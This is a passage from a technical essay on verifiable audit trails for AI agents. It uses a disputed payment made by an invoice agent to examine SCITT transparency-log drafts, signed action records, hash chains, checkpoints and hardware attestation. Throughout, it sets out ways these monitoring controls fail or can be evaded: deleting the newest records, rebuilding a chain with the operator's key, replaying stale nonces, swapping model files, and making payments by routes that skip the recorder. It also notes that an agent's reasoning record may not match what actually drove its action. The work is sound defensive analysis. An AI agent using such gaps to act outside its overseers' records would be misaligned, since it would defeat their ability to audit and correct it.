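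### What Certificate Transparency's record shows

Monitors, unlike witnesses, read the log's entries and look for ones that should not exist. In September 2015, Google found in the certificate logs that Thawte, a Symantec subsidiary, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Further investigation turned up many more improper certificates, and Chrome eventually stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

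A transparency log helps owners only if they monitor it. The Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, the first of them in February 2024. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs its own certificate-monitoring service, learned of them only in September 2025 and admitted that its alerts had failed.

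The logs have also had faults. In 2020 DigiCert reported that intruders had compromised the signing key of one of its logs through a flaw in server-management software. In 2021 a single accidental bit flip left another DigiCert log, Yeti 2022, with entries that did not match its signed root. An outside monitor found the mismatch when it recomputed the tree. DigiCert could not repair the log because that would have required a different entry with the same SHA-256 digest, so it had to stop adding certificates to it.

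These cases suggest that transparency works well when someone has a reason to monitor the log and can search it. Certificate logs are public, their entries can be searched by domain name, and browsers require certificate authorities to register certificates. A SCITT log may be open only to a limited group, and its entries may contain only digests. No browser enforces registration, so a company that leaves a payment record unregistered faces consequences only if its bank, customers or regulator imposes them. The supplier would also find it hard to monitor the log itself, because it would need to know which service the company uses and which subject the company chose, and a payment reference that exists only in the company's accounts is hard to search for.

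## Signed records of what an agent did

A transparency log accepts any payload, so the company still has to decide what to write down about the 4,800-euro payment. Five drafts from 2026 propose different formats. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the company sign a record of each consequential action and an independent custodian keep the records in a log. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) defines a signed permit created before the action. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) defines a "capsule" for every outcome, including refusals. Toraman (2026) links signed records, one per action, into a chain. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) covers the whole conversation around an action.

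| Draft | Who signs | When | Main fields | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirdag | The company that operates the agent | As each consequential action happens | Action type, agent, operator, chain of delegation, tool calls, digests of input and outcome, sequence number | What did the agent do, and is the series complete? |
| Munoz | The issuer of the permit, which may also run the log | Before the action, and again after it | Policy, decision (allow, deny or challenge), digest of the request; later, digests of the request sent and the response | Did the policy allow exactly this request? |
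| Mih | Any number of keys, or none | After every verdict | Operator, agent, checks that ran, decision, whether a human acted, state of the effect | What became of this action, even if something stopped it? |
| Toraman | The control point that the agent's actions pass through | When that point decides on or dispatches an action | Action, risk class, verdict, digest of the parameters, link to the previous record | What did the company record, and has the record changed? |
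| Birkholz and colleagues | Whoever records the conversation | After the conversation or a part of it | Messages, tool calls and results, reasoning, system events | What led up to the action? |

All five are individual drafts, and Emirdag's April version passed its stated expiry date on 15 October 2026. Toraman calls the records receipts, but the company signs them itself. In SCITT, a transparency service issues the receipts.

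### Custodians, permits, capsules and conversations

Emirdag's custodian must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour, which avoids the weakness of a company keeping its own log. Each record carries its sequence number and chain digests in the protected header, so the custodian can check the series without opening the payload. Under its registration policy, the custodian must check that the records link correctly, their times are in order and no sequence numbers are missing. If the company submitted record 40 and then record 42, the custodian would notice immediately rather than months later in a dispute. Emirdag also relies on SCITT to guarantee that two readers never see different versions of the series. That guarantee requires witnesses or a comparison of roots as well as receipts, as the forked log showed.

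Munoz's permit contains a digest of the exact request that the agent is about to send. After the agent sends it, the company signs a closure record with a digest of the request that went out and digests of the response. If someone changed the account number between approval and sending, the two request digests should differ. However, Munoz's reference implementation copies the second digest from the first, so comparing them cannot reveal a change. A separate check has to stop a changed request before it is sent. The implementation also doesn't yet produce COSE envelopes or fully meet the closure requirement.

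Before computing the digest, Munoz's method removes passwords and keys from the request, along with values that vary between attempts, such as timestamps and idempotency keys (unique numbers that stop a payment service from carrying out the same order twice). A retry therefore has the same digest as the original. A separate second payment of 4,800 euros to the same account also has the same digest if nothing else in the order differs, so the digest alone cannot distinguish a retry from a second payment.

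Mih's main contribution is the rule that refused actions must also be recorded, each in a capsule with the verdict "blocked". If the agent misreads an invoice and tries to pay 48,000 euros, and the spending limit stops it, a log of successful payments would not show the attempt. An auditor could not tell from that log whether the limit had ever worked.

The capsule also separates an attempt from a result. In Mih's June version, an effect can be marked planned, dispatched, confirmed, failed or reverted, and the company may write "confirmed" only with a digest of the response it observed. Another field shows whether the control point observed the effect directly or only passed on a claim from the program that ran the action. A flag for human involvement may be true only when a person acted on this particular decision. Marta approved payments up to 5,000 euros but never looked at this invoice,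 so the capsule for the disputed payment should name a policy as the approver.

In the November version, a signature covers only the capsule's 32-byte identifier, a digest of its content, so several parties can sign the same capsule independently. Mih leaves each reader to decide whether a signing key was authorized to sign for the company, for example by matching it to a SPIFFE ID. The signed identifier lacks the issuer and subject that SCITT requires, so registering a capsule takes a separate signed statement.

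Emirdag's and Mih's records hold digests of what the agent received. A conversation record can hold the full invoice text, the bank's replies and the model's visible reasoning, so an expert could check whether the account ending 3317 came from the invoice or from the model. It would also hold the bank details of everyone involved, which is a good reason to register only its digest.

*Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026), an early working copy of the conversation draft, based the format on 1,452 sessions from five coding agents. The agents' logs varied a great deal. Cursor's had no timestamps, session identifiers or model names, so the conversion program generated the identifiers and entered "unknown" for the model. A signature over the converted record also covers those invented values. Codex stored some reasoning in encrypted form, which a record can preserve but an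 auditor can't read. Birkholz and colleagues warn that even readable reasoning may mislead, because it can differ from the process that produced the action.

### The payment as a signed record

In Toraman's format, the record of the payment might look like this, with invented and shortened digests.

```
{
  "spec":   "noa.receipt/0.1",
  "id":     "pay-0041",
  "ts":     "2026-03-17T14:02:00Z",
  "scope":  { "chain": "invoice-agent" },
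  "agent":  { "id": "invoice-agent", "principal": "HUMAN" },
  "action": { "id": "bank.create_payment",
              "canonical": "payment.send",
              "riskClass": "HIGH",
              "paramsHash": "sha256:51d0…",
              "reversible": false },
  "governance": { "mode": "on",
                  "verdict": "EXECUTED",
                  "sandboxed": false,
                  "approval": { "by": "marta",
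                                "at": "2026-03-17T09:10:00Z" } },
  "chain":  { "seq": 41,
              "prevHash": "sha256:b82e…",
              "hash": "sha256:f3a6…" },
  "sig":    { "alg": "ed25519", "kid": "pay-key-3", "value": "…" }
}
```

The company's software builds it in five steps.

1. It gives the record the next number, 41, and copies the digest of record 40 into prevHash.
2. It leaves out the two values that it can't know yet, chain.hash and sig.value, and converts the rest into canonical bytes, a form in which the same content always produces the same bytes. The method is JCS (JSON Canonicalization Scheme, RFC 8785), which removes spacing, sorts the fields of each object by name and fixes how to write numbers and special characters. The result starts with {"action":{"canonical":"payment.send","id":
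3. It computes the SHA-256 digest of those bytes, f3a6…, and enters it as chain.hash.
4. It signs a fixed 21-character label followed by the 32 bytes of the digest, and enters the signature as sig.value.
5. To register the record, it wraps the whole object in a COSE envelope that names an issuer and a subject, and signs the envelope. The transparency service then returns its receipt.

A checker repeats steps 2 and 3, compares the digest and verifies both signatures, which may be made with different keys. The checker needs the public keys but no access to the agent or the company's systems. Toraman's reference implementation doesn't yet emit all the header claims that step 5 needs.

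The record contains neither the amount nor the account number, because Toraman forbids companies to include prompts, tool arguments or secrets. The paramsHash field commits the company to the order's details. An attacker could find the account number by testing guesses against a plain digest, so Toraman also allows a keyed digest, which only someone with the company's secret key can compute. This hides the details from strangers, but the supplier cannot check the digest without the company's help, and nobody can check it if the company destroys the key. A plain digest of the details combined with a long random value would serve the supplier better in a dispute, because the company could later reveal that value with the order and let anyone repeat the calculation.

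### Which deletions the chain exposes

Suppose the chain contains records 0 to 43 at the end of 17 March, and the company later wants to hide something.

| What the company does | What a checker sees | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Removes record 41 | Record 42 points to f3a6…, but the record before it has the digest b82e…, and a number is missing | Yes |
| Removes records 0 to 39 | The chain starts at number 40, with a link to a missing record | Yes |
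| Removes record 43 | Records 0 to 42 link perfectly, and nothing points to a later one | No |
| Removes records 41 to 43 | The chain appears to end at record 40 | No |
| Removes record 41, then renumbers and re-signs the later ones | Every link and signature verifies | No |

Each record points to the one before it, so the chain protects a record only through the records that follow, which leaves the newest record unprotected. A rebuilt chain also goes unnoticed, because the company holds the signing key and can produce as many consistent histories as it likes. The chain does stop outsiders and staff without the key from rewriting records in the middle.

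A checkpoint, which is a signed note of where the chain ended at a given time, closes much of this gap. An example is "record 43, digest 77c1…" at 18:00. Anyone who holds this checkpoint will notice if the chain they receive in April stops at record 42. They will also notice the rebuilt chain, because changing an earlier record changes every digest after it. A checkpoint from noon would reveal neither, since the payment had not yet happened. Records newer than the last checkpoint are still easy to drop, and Toraman leaves the interval between checkpoints to the operator.

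The company must also be unable to withhold a checkpoint. If only the company has the 18:00 checkpoint, it can hand over the noon one and claim that no later one exists. Registering one checkpoint a day with an outside transparency service prevents this, because each checkpoint commits the company to every record before it.

Registering only checkpoints makes later checks more laborious, because the supplier needs every record between record 41 and a registered checkpoint and has to recompute each link. Munoz's proposed receipts work this way, with periodic checkpoints signed over the ends of all of an operator's chains. If 300 records separate a payment from its checkpoint, the supplier must check 300 links, whereas a proof from a Merkle tree of 300 entries needs at most nine digests. The 300 records may also reveal when the company paid others. Neither method detects a payment that never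 reached the recorder.

### Approval, reported success and actual effect

In July 2026, reviewers on the SCITT mailing list found that the phrase "real-world outcome" in Toraman's first version combined claims that can fail separately. The August version separates these into three claims.

| Claim | What would support it here | How it could fail although record 41 verifies |
|---|---|---|
| A named person approved this exact action before it ran | Marta's own signature over the amount and account number, with proof that she made it before 14:02 | The company entered her name itself |
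| The downstream system reported success | A signed reply from the bank | The bank's "accepted" meant only that it had queued the order |
| The intended effect occurred | A statement from a witness to the money's arrival, such as the recipient's bank | The transfer bounced after the bank accepted it |

Record 41 establishes none of the three. Nobody authenticates the label in its approval field, and the company can write any time beside it. Toraman allows the approval time to be later than the record's own time and tells verifiers not to infer the order of events from the two. The verdict "EXECUTED" can mean that the control point sent the order or only that it tried to.

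Toraman keeps the supporting evidence in separate signed documents that refer to the record by digest. This is partly because the record format rejects unknown fields so that every program computes the same digest. Separate documents also let different parties sign, which matters more for the supplier. If the company's key signs both the approval and the report of success, the second signature adds little. The verifier has to work out how the signers are related, because neither signer may vouch for its own independence. A missing document is no evidence either way, so a verifier must not treat the lack of a bank reply as proof that the payment failed.

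Most of these documents don't have a format yet. Toraman's draft describes a verifier that would judge all three claims but doesn't define its inputs and outputs, so nobody can yet build a conforming one. A companion draft of 14 August covers the effect of payments by checking a public ledger. An ordinary euro transfer doesn't appear on a public ledger, so a bank would have to be the witness for this payment.

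The other drafts support parts of the same list. A permit under Munoz's draft comes closest to prior approval, although the company's policy system signs it rather than Marta. The "confirmed" status in Mih's draft matches the bank's reply. Toraman's draft requires a criterion for the effect to be fixed before the action, and the usefulness of the evidence depends on that criterion. If the criterion was "the account ending 3317 receives 4,800 euros", the effect occurred even though the supplier still has no money. Even with perfect evidence for all three claims, the parties could still dispute which account number was on the invoice.

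### Agreeing on the bytes

If the bank also kept action records, an investigator would want to match its record of the payment with the company's. Comparing the two paramsHash values would not work, because Toraman lets each company decide what goes into that digest and how. Two companies can therefore get different values from identical details.

The same problem came up at the hackathon before the IETF's Vienna meeting in July 2026. Mih reported the results to the SCITT group. According to the IETF slides, there were seven independent parties, each with its own kind of record, including delegations, human approvals and session logs. Results from four codebases matched byte for byte. The joint test with Microsoft, in which one statement received two types of receipt, also took place there. In another test, the Agent Passport System project passed all six of Mih's test cases, including ones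 designed to fail at a particular stage.

The agreement was narrower than these figures suggest. Mih's software was one of the two parties in every test that *Canonical Payload Binding* (Mih and Sokolov, 2026) describes in detail, so the tests show that several formats work with Mih's, not that they work with one another. One test, of a gate between two agents, ran on a single machine. In the delegation test, two separately written JCS programs produced the same digest, which is good evidence that JCS itself is reliable. However, the sample record had no empty fields, so it didn't test the step on which the formats differed most.

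The hackathon's main finding was that every party had devised its own way to convert a payload to bytes and derive an identifier from them. Drafts from outside the hackathon add still more methods.

| Format | How it gets from a record to a digest |
|---|---|
| Mih's capsules, as of July | Remove empty fields and the record's own identifier, then apply JCS |
| Agent Passport System | Standardise the Unicode text, sort by character code, then apply JCS |
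| Lee's permit receipts | Use the exact canonical bytes of the request |
| Munoz | Remove credentials and changeable values, then sort; only newer versions follow JCS strictly |
| Toraman | Remove two fields, apply JCS and change nothing else |

The company's software might write a payment order as {"amount":"4800.00","note":null}, while the bank's software writes the same order as {"amount":"4800.00"}. Mih's July method dropped empty fields, so both versions gave the same digest. Under plain JCS, which Toraman uses, the digests differ completely, and an investigator who compared them would wrongly suspect tampering.

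Tom Sato, another participant, ran into a subtler version of the problem. The record and the log were both correct, but Sato's program built its log entry from the 64 hexadecimal characters of a digest, and the proof failed until the program used the 32 bytes those characters represent.

With ten formats, there are 45 pairs that someone might have to reconcile, and an auditor would need ten procedures. Mih therefore asked the SCITT group in Vienna to adopt one rule for turning payloads into signed statements, without specifying what the payloads mean. Three days later, on 27 July, Mih and Sokolov published a first draft.

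Under the proposal, each format declares one method from a public list and names the fields to leave out. The verifier always recomputes the identifier instead of trusting the one written in the record. A record can also cite another document, such as Marta's approval, by its type and digest. The verifier uses the type to determine how to compute the digest, then reports one of four results: malformed, unresolved (it lacks the document or the rules), failed or verified. Identical digests count as a match only if the same method produced both.

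On 18 August Mih and Sokolov withdrew the draft's original method, which removed empty fields, in favour of plain JCS. A survey had found that only Mih's reference implementation removed these fields, and a check of 203 records had found that 191 had identical bytes without this step. The other 12 were proofs of concept. Verifiers may still accept an old record under the withdrawn method, but only with cryptographic proof that it existed before that date. A date inside the record or in a source-code history does not count. A company could supply this proof if it had registered its records with a service that timestamps its receipts.

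The working group had not adopted the proposal by late November. Version 03, dated 5 September, was still Mih and Sokolov's individual draft. Competing methods also exist. In August, Toraman published a draft for a digest that ties an approval to the exact attempt to carry it out, and Mih and Sokolov list another proposal, by Hillier, whose identifiers are incompatible with theirs.

The November version of Mih's capsule draft accepts only plain JCS and the newest record format, and a verifier that follows it must reject anything older. A company that adopted capsules in June would have to keep an old version of the verifying software to check its early records.

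## Joining the four into one audit trail

An action record such as record 41 shows what the company wrote down about the payment. To tie it to the build, the machine and the program's name, the company has to cite the other documents by digest. No published standard describes the whole chain, so the one shown here for the 4,800-euro payment combines existing standards, products and drafts.

### The payment, from build to log

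Eight digests hold the trail together. All the values are illustrative.

| Label | Digest of | Value |
|---|---|---|
| IMAGE | The agent's container image | 9c41… |
| MODEL | The signed list of the model's files | 4be8… |
| MANDATE | Marta's approval of payments up to 5,000 euros | 88d5… |
| ORDER | The payment order | 51d0… |
| REPLY | The bank's reply to the order | 2fa7… |
| EVIDENCE | The server's signed report on itself, made just after the payment | 61bb… |
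| VERDICT | The verifier's signed result for that report | d94a… |
| RECORD | Record 41 | f3a6… |

1. On 3 March the build service builds the image and signs its provenance, which contains IMAGE. The model's publisher has already signed a manifest with the root digest MODEL. Both signatures usually come in DSSE envelopes, but a SCITT log accepts only COSE. The company therefore signs a digest of each file in a COSE hash envelope, registers both envelopes and keeps the receipts.
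2. The security team checks the provenance and gives IMAGE and MODEL to the verifier as reference values.
3. At 08:00 on 17 March the server starts. Its evidence includes the image's digest and the model's, because the inference server hashes the weights as it loads them. The verifier finds that both match and issues a passing verdict.
4. Only then does the identity issuer give the agent a one-hour certificate for spiffe://pay.example/finance/invoice-agent. It asks for a new verdict at every renewal, most recently at 14:00.
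5. At 14:01:56 the payment service starts its own check of the server, which passes three seconds later. The agent signs the order with the key behind its certificate, and the bank replies.
6. The verifier sends a second nonce. The server computes SHA-256(nonce ‖ REPLY) and includes the result in new signed evidence. The verifier judges this evidence and signs the verdict.
7. The company completes record 41 and signs a linking document that cites the other items. It registers both.

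Step 6 is needed even after step 5 because evidence signed before the payment can't cover a reply that didn't exist yet. Without the second report, the company could later attach a different reply to the same genuine evidence.

The linking document is needed because Toraman's format for record 41 rejects extra fields. Its main claims come from Sokolov (2026), *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, an individual draft.

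```
{
  "sub":                       "spiffe://pay.example/finance/invoice-agent",
  "eat_nonce":                 "mW3rT8yKc5LpZ0dX",
  "aep_action_id":             "pay-0041",
  "aep_authority_ref":         "88d5…",   (MANDATE)
  "aep_action_digest":         "51d0…",   (ORDER)
  "aep_outcome_digest":        "2fa7…",   (REPLY)
  "aep_previous_digest":       "b82e…",   (record 40)
  "aep_platform_evidence_ref": "61bb…",   (EVIDENCE)
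  "verdict_digest":            "d94a…",   (VERDICT)
  "record_digest":             "f3a6…"    (RECORD)
}
```

Sokolov's vocabulary has no claim for the agent's name or the current record's own digest, and its one reference to the platform can point to the evidence or the verdict, but not both. The company therefore puts the name in the ordinary JWT claim "sub" and adds its own fields for the digest and the second platform reference, although an ordinary EAT receiver would ignore those two fields. IMAGE and MODEL don't appear because they are in the evidence the document cites.

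### Which joints exist today

In the table, "standard" means an RFC or a current SLSA or SPIFFE specification defines the connection. "Product" means available software makes the connection, but no such specification defines it. "Proposed" means only drafts or research prototypes describe it. Project Veraison, which appears in one row, is an open-source verifier.

| Joint | Status | What covers it, and what is missing |
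|---|---|---|
| Source code to image | Standard | SLSA provenance |
| Model's files to one signed digest | Product | NVIDIA signs its catalogue in OpenSSF's format; SLSA has no levels for models |
| Provenance to log | Standard | RFC 9943, with RFC 9995 for the hash envelope |
| Logged digests to reference values | Product | Veraison reads CoRIM, which is still a draft; the company converts the provenance itself |
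| Running image to evidence | Standard | The measurements claim in RFC 9711 |
| Loaded model to evidence | Proposed | Prototypes and individual drafts |
| Verdict to identity | Proposed | The WIMSE group's agent framework allows it but doesn't require it; SPIRE can check the image's digest without a hardware verdict |
| Identity to connection | Standard | An X.509-SVID with mutual TLS |
| Identity to the exact order | Proposed | The WIMSE draft on signed web requests |
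| Order, reply and evidence to action record | Proposed | Sokolov's draft |
| Identity to action record | Proposed | Mih's capsule draft leaves each reader to match the signing key to a name |
| Action record to log | Standard | RFC 9943 and RFC 9942 |

Each family handles its own part of the trail well. Most of the proposals concern places where one family's output has to appear in another family's document. A company that built the whole trail today would have to design those connections itself, and an auditor would need the company's documentation to check them.

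Even connections covered by a standard can fail in practice. According to the IETF slides from Vienna, Microsoft's test log could not accept Action State Group's signed statement because the log's registration policy required a different kind of issuer identity. The joint test therefore used a statement that Microsoft had signed. The teams also found that relying parties could not identify the issuer of a statement with only a key number unless they had agreed on a list of keys beforehand.

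### Sokolov's link between the record and the machine

Sokolov's draft starts from the problem that every action record is written by the same software whose integrity is in doubt. It treats the record as a second piece of RATS evidence, alongside the machine's own evidence, and links the two by digest.

Its worked example resembles the invoice case. A person approves a mandate that lets a program pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount before an expiry date. When the program submits a payment, the recorder stores digests of the mandate, the instruction and the result, along with a reference to the platform evidence. This mandate is narrower than Marta's approval, which set a limit but named no supplier. If her approval had named the supplier and its account, it would not have covered an order to pay any other account.

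In the draft, the verifier judges the platform, and the relying party separately decides, under its own policy, whether the payment was authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. The separation matters when someone reuses an old payment number or pairs an order with the wrong mandate, because the payment can be unauthorised even when the platform is sound.

Sokolov tested part of the idea with Veraison and a software imitation of a TPM, the security chip found in most computers. A TPM has registers that software cannot set directly but can only extend:

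new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ digest)

The test extended one register with the digest of an action's outcome and had the TPM sign the register values together with a nonce. Veraison returned these results.

| What Sokolov submitted | Overall verdict | Rating of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine evidence with the expected outcome | Affirming | 2, affirming |
| Genuine evidence with a different outcome | Contraindicated | 33, a warning |
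| Evidence with one byte changed after signing | Contraindicated | 99, signature problem |

If the payment service read only the software rating in the second row, it would find a warning, even though the overall verdict amounted to a refusal.

The test also exposed two design problems. Every new action record changes the register, so a verifier can't be given the correct final value in advance. Sokolov had to supply it by hand for one fixed record. The draft proposes approving the value the register holds before the record is added, then having the verifier replay the extension and compare the result with the signed value.

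The other problem was more serious, because Veraison's reference code for TPMs never compared the nonce in the evidence with the one it had sent. A replayed report with an approved register value could have received an affirming verdict. Sokolov's fix has the code extract the nonce as a claim and the policy reject a mismatch. The draft notes that this was community reference code, not a production service. Still, a company that adopted it unchanged would have had no protection against replay.

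The test used a software TPM, so it showed that the digests can bind to each other but not that hardware protects them. It bound the outcome's digest but not the key that signs the records, so a deployment would also have to measure that key or the recorder. Sokolov acknowledges that the combination doesn't turn a self-reported action into an independently observed one. The draft, now in version 06 of 31 August 2026, doesn't define a complete EAT profile, and it includes a question for the RATS group about whether existing mechanisms already cover the pattern.

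### Four questions about one action

Sokolov's draft covers one link in a wider scheme. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026) divides the evidence about an action into four slots, which different record formats can fill.

| Slot | Question | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | Was the agent permitted to act? | A permit for this order |
| WHO | Which person authorised exactly this action? | Nobody; Marta approved only a limit |
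| WHAT | What did the agent do? | Record 41 |
| AUDIT | Did the software enforce its rules, in order? | The evidence, tied to the record |

Each slot must be verifiable separately and may rest on a different party's key, so compromising one doesn't automatically compromise the others. The original plan, in the July version, joined the slots by having each refer to the same digest of the action, computed with a shared formula. By August the formula was gone, and each format now defines its own digest. If two formats don't hash the same bytes in the same way, a signed cross-reference has to name both formats and both digests.

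This reflects the variety of formats more accurately but gives the auditor more work. At the Vienna hackathon, a permit and a mandate for the same payment used different byte forms, and a capsule cited both by digest. An outside tester reran the frozen inputs on another machine, and all 56 checks passed, although the formats' owners had not yet reviewed the results.

A published test pack contains one valid example, 13 faulty ones and 13 controls that show whether a check has silently stopped running. The pack targets the July version, and Mih and colleagues treat it as a candidate until another party reproduces the results. They also say registration rules out equivocation, but a receipt alone cannot do that, as the forked log showed.

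*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes the broader architecture that Mih and colleagues defer to. It links a user's intent, the delegations that follow, the permissions in force and the actions taken. It uses RATS to show where a record came from and SCITT to make the record's existence undeniable.

### The auditor's procedure

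Suppose the supplier hires an expert, and the company hands over the documents in the trail. Mih and colleagues recommend that each check end in one of five results, of which only the first counts as passing: pass, fail, not evaluated (an earlier check failed), unsupported (the checker doesn't know the format) or indeterminate (the documents can't settle it).

1. Before opening the documents, list the keys to trust: those of the log, the chip maker, the verifier, the build service, the model's publisher, the company's identity authority and the company itself.
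2. Verify the receipts for record 41, the linking document and the two provenance envelopes, and note any registration times. Compare the log's root with one that another party holds.
3. Recompute RECORD from the record's canonical bytes, verify the signature, and check the links to records 40 and 42.
4. Obtain the original approval, order and bank reply. Recompute MANDATE, ORDER and REPLY, and compare them with the linking document.
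5. Recompute EVIDENCE and trace its signature to the chip maker. Check that the signed data contains SHA-256(nonce ‖ REPLY).
6. Compare that nonce with the verifier's own record of what it sent, and when. A passing verdict doesn't replace this step, as the Veraison test showed.
7. Compare the image and model digests in the evidence with IMAGE and MODEL in the logged provenance. Confirm that the company registered that provenance before 17 March.
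8. Check the provenance itself: the builder, the source branch and the model publisher's signature.
9. Verify the order's signature against the agent's certificate. Ask for the issuer's records of the verdict that led to that certificate.
10. Check that the approval covered this amount and date, and that no other record uses the number pay-0041.
11. Report every result separately.

The auditor should identify each document by its digest, never by its file name. During the hackathon, a team regenerated a bundle of evidence under an unchanged name, and someone replaced a published code revision that others had cited. The teams noticed these changes only because they recomputed the digests.

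Step 6 depends most on the company's cooperation. If the company runs the verifier, it also keeps the list of nonces, and the auditor must trust the company about when each was sent. Using an outside verifier, or having the company register each nonce when it is sent, would remove that weakness.

### Three failures

In the first case, someone replaces the model's files on the server before the 08:00 start, and the security team has forgotten to give MODEL to the verifier. In the second, the company rewrites record 41 in April so that a false order matches the account the supplier says it gave, then signs the record again. In the third, the server's software reuses the morning's nonce in step 6 of the payment, and the verifier doesn't detect the reuse.

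| Auditor's check | Model swapped | Record altered | Stale nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts (2) | Pass | Fail: the receipt belongs to f3a6… | Pass |
| Record and chain (3) | Pass | Signature passes; the link from record 42 fails | Pass |
| Original documents (4) | Pass | Fail: the order doesn't match ORDER | Pass |
| Hardware signature and reply (5) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Nonce (6) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
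| Image and model (7) | Image passes; model fails | Pass | Not evaluated |
| Order's signature (9) | Pass | Fail: the March key didn't sign this order | Pass |

The swapped model reaches a payment only because the verifier's policy has no reference value for MODEL. With that value, the verifier would have rejected the server at 08:00, and the agent would never have received a certificate. The auditor finds the swap later by comparing the evidence with the logged manifest. If the evidence had contained no model digest, which is likely while the link between evidence and manifest is only a proposal, the result would have been indeterminate, and the company could still have claimed to run the approved model.

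The altered record fails several checks, and detecting the change doesn't depend on any one of them. The company can re-sign the record, but it can't change the log or the linking document it registered in March. The platform checks on the machine still pass, so they can't show whether someone edited the record afterwards.

The stale nonce is Sokolov's boundary case from Vienna. As a formula, the rule is:

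combined claim = record valid AND platform valid AND digests match

Here the platform part of the bundle fails, so the auditor accepts the record but rejects the claim that it came from an approved machine, citing the nonce. Rejecting the whole bundle would help the company, because the supplier may want to hold the company to what it recorded.

The refusal matters because the old nonce doesn't show when the server signed the evidence. Suppose the bank's reply contained an unpredictable transaction number. The evidence covers that reply, so the server must have signed the evidence after the bank answered. But the company could have run the hotfix build on 17 March, restored the approved image a week later, and signed the evidence then. A dated receipt showing that the log registered the linking document at 14:03 would show that the server signed before then, because the document cites EVIDENCE.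 The auditor could report this as a separate finding, but the nonce check would still fail.

### What companies have already combined

The sources on the four families describe no deployed system that joins them all, but several companies combine two or three of the functions, generally in their own formats.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, is the strongest example. In its 2024 post *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple committed to listing the measurements of all production software in an append-only public log. It also promised to publish the software images within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant updates came out, whichever was sooner. Phones send data only to servers that attest to running logged software, so Apple has a reason to log everything, much as certificate authorities do because Chrome rejects unlogged certificates. Nothing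 comparable forces the invoice company to register its agent.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google's cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. Apple added two safeguards against weaknesses in hardware evidence. It keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the fleet, so a genuine chip from elsewhere should not pass for one of its servers. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. The second safeguard partly answers an objection, quoted in InfoQ's (2025) coverage of a Google service, that a TEE's manufacturer holds the keys and could share access. Apple said the protections on Google's cloud were still being phased in over the summer.

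An outside researcher can compare Apple's published software with the log and test live servers in a research mode through Apple's bounty programme. Such testing found a flaw, since fixed, that let an altered server in Apple's research environment produce the same attestation result as a clean one (Belfiore, 2026, *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private Cloud Compute*).

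For other parts, outsiders depend on an auditor. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes Ernst & Young's examination of the system that provisions the servers, for the year to 30 April 2026. This is conformity attestation, used alongside hardware attestation. The log lists software, not individual requests, so a user could not use it to prove what the system answered on a certain day.

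Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own chips, and outsiders initially had to rely more on the auditor. Google said that an external auditor had validated the design and that deeper independent verification would follow. The auditor, the security firm NCC Group (2025), had access to documentation and code that the public lacks. It reviewed whether the service's binaries matched its transparency log, and noted limits to its coverage. According to The Hacker News (2025), NCC Group also found that timing differences in the relay that hides users' addresses could unmask users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because the traffic of many users obscures the signal. Meta's Private Processing has similar aims, according to InfoQ.

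These services protect a user's data while a model processes it. A project by two Dell researchers covers the earlier part of the trail, the making of the model. Sun and Evans (2026) presented it on 6 October 2026 at an OpenSSF event, and it combines four parts:

- Marquez, a tool that tracks which data and jobs produced which results
- RATS attestation of the machines that do the training
- SLSA provenance for the finished model, signed with Sigstore
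- adapters that turn events from the training tools into signed RATS tokens

The pipeline lets work continue only after attestation succeeds, and it detects stages that nobody verified or that ran in the wrong order. It could therefore back the MODEL digest in the invoice example much better than a publisher's signature alone could. The abstract gives no measurements and mentions neither SPIFFE nor SCITT. An outsider could check the model's signature, but would need the researchers' own records to check its training history.

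## What the combined evidence still cannot show

All eleven steps of the auditor's procedure can pass even if the supplier's money is still missing. The trail covers only the actions that reached the recorder, and it identifies the agent's model but does not show how that model will behave. It also relies on records that the company may have to delete, and on signatures that may become possible to forge before a dispute ends.

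### Actions that never reached the log

If the invoice agent's server still holds a login for the bank's website from testing, anyone who controls the agent could pay through the website without passing the control point that writes the action records. Records 40, 41 and 42 would still link correctly. A registered checkpoint reveals whether the company deleted records from the end of a chain, but not whether an action went unrecorded. Toraman lists this among the things a record does not attest, and forbids implementers and relying parties to imply otherwise. The draft also has no rule about which agents may write to a chain, so anyone whose key the verifier trusts can append well-formed records under a new agent name.

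One remedy is a mandatory gateway, the only program that can make payments. The bank accepts orders only from spiffe://pay.example/finance/payment-gateway, and no other program can obtain that name. For each payment, the gateway registers a record of the planned order, waits for the receipt, sends the order, and registers the outcome. If it crashes halfway, the log holds a plan without an outcome, which an auditor can spot. However, payments stop whenever the transparency service is down, and adding an emergency bypass would again allow unlogged payments.

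The company still runs the gateway and could bypass it by opening an account at another bank. Attestation can show that the approved gateway program was running, and an expert can read its source code to confirm that it records every order it sends, but neither shows whether another route exists. For that, the auditor needs a list that the company didn't write, such as the bank's statement. If the statement shows 300 payments in March and the log holds 299, one went unrecorded. A random sample of 30 would include the missing payment only one time in ten, so the auditor should compare the whole list. Many agent actions have no such list, since nobody outside the company counts the files an agent reads or the internal messages it sends.

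When an action does involve another organisation, that organisation can sign its own part. *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026), an individual draft, describes such an exchange. If the company asked its bank to make a payment, the exchange would run as follows.

1. The company signs a request addressed to the bank, with a digest of the order, a nonce, a timestamp and a validity period.
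2. The bank verifies the company's identity and checks the order against fixed rules, such as a spending limit, at the point where the money would leave.
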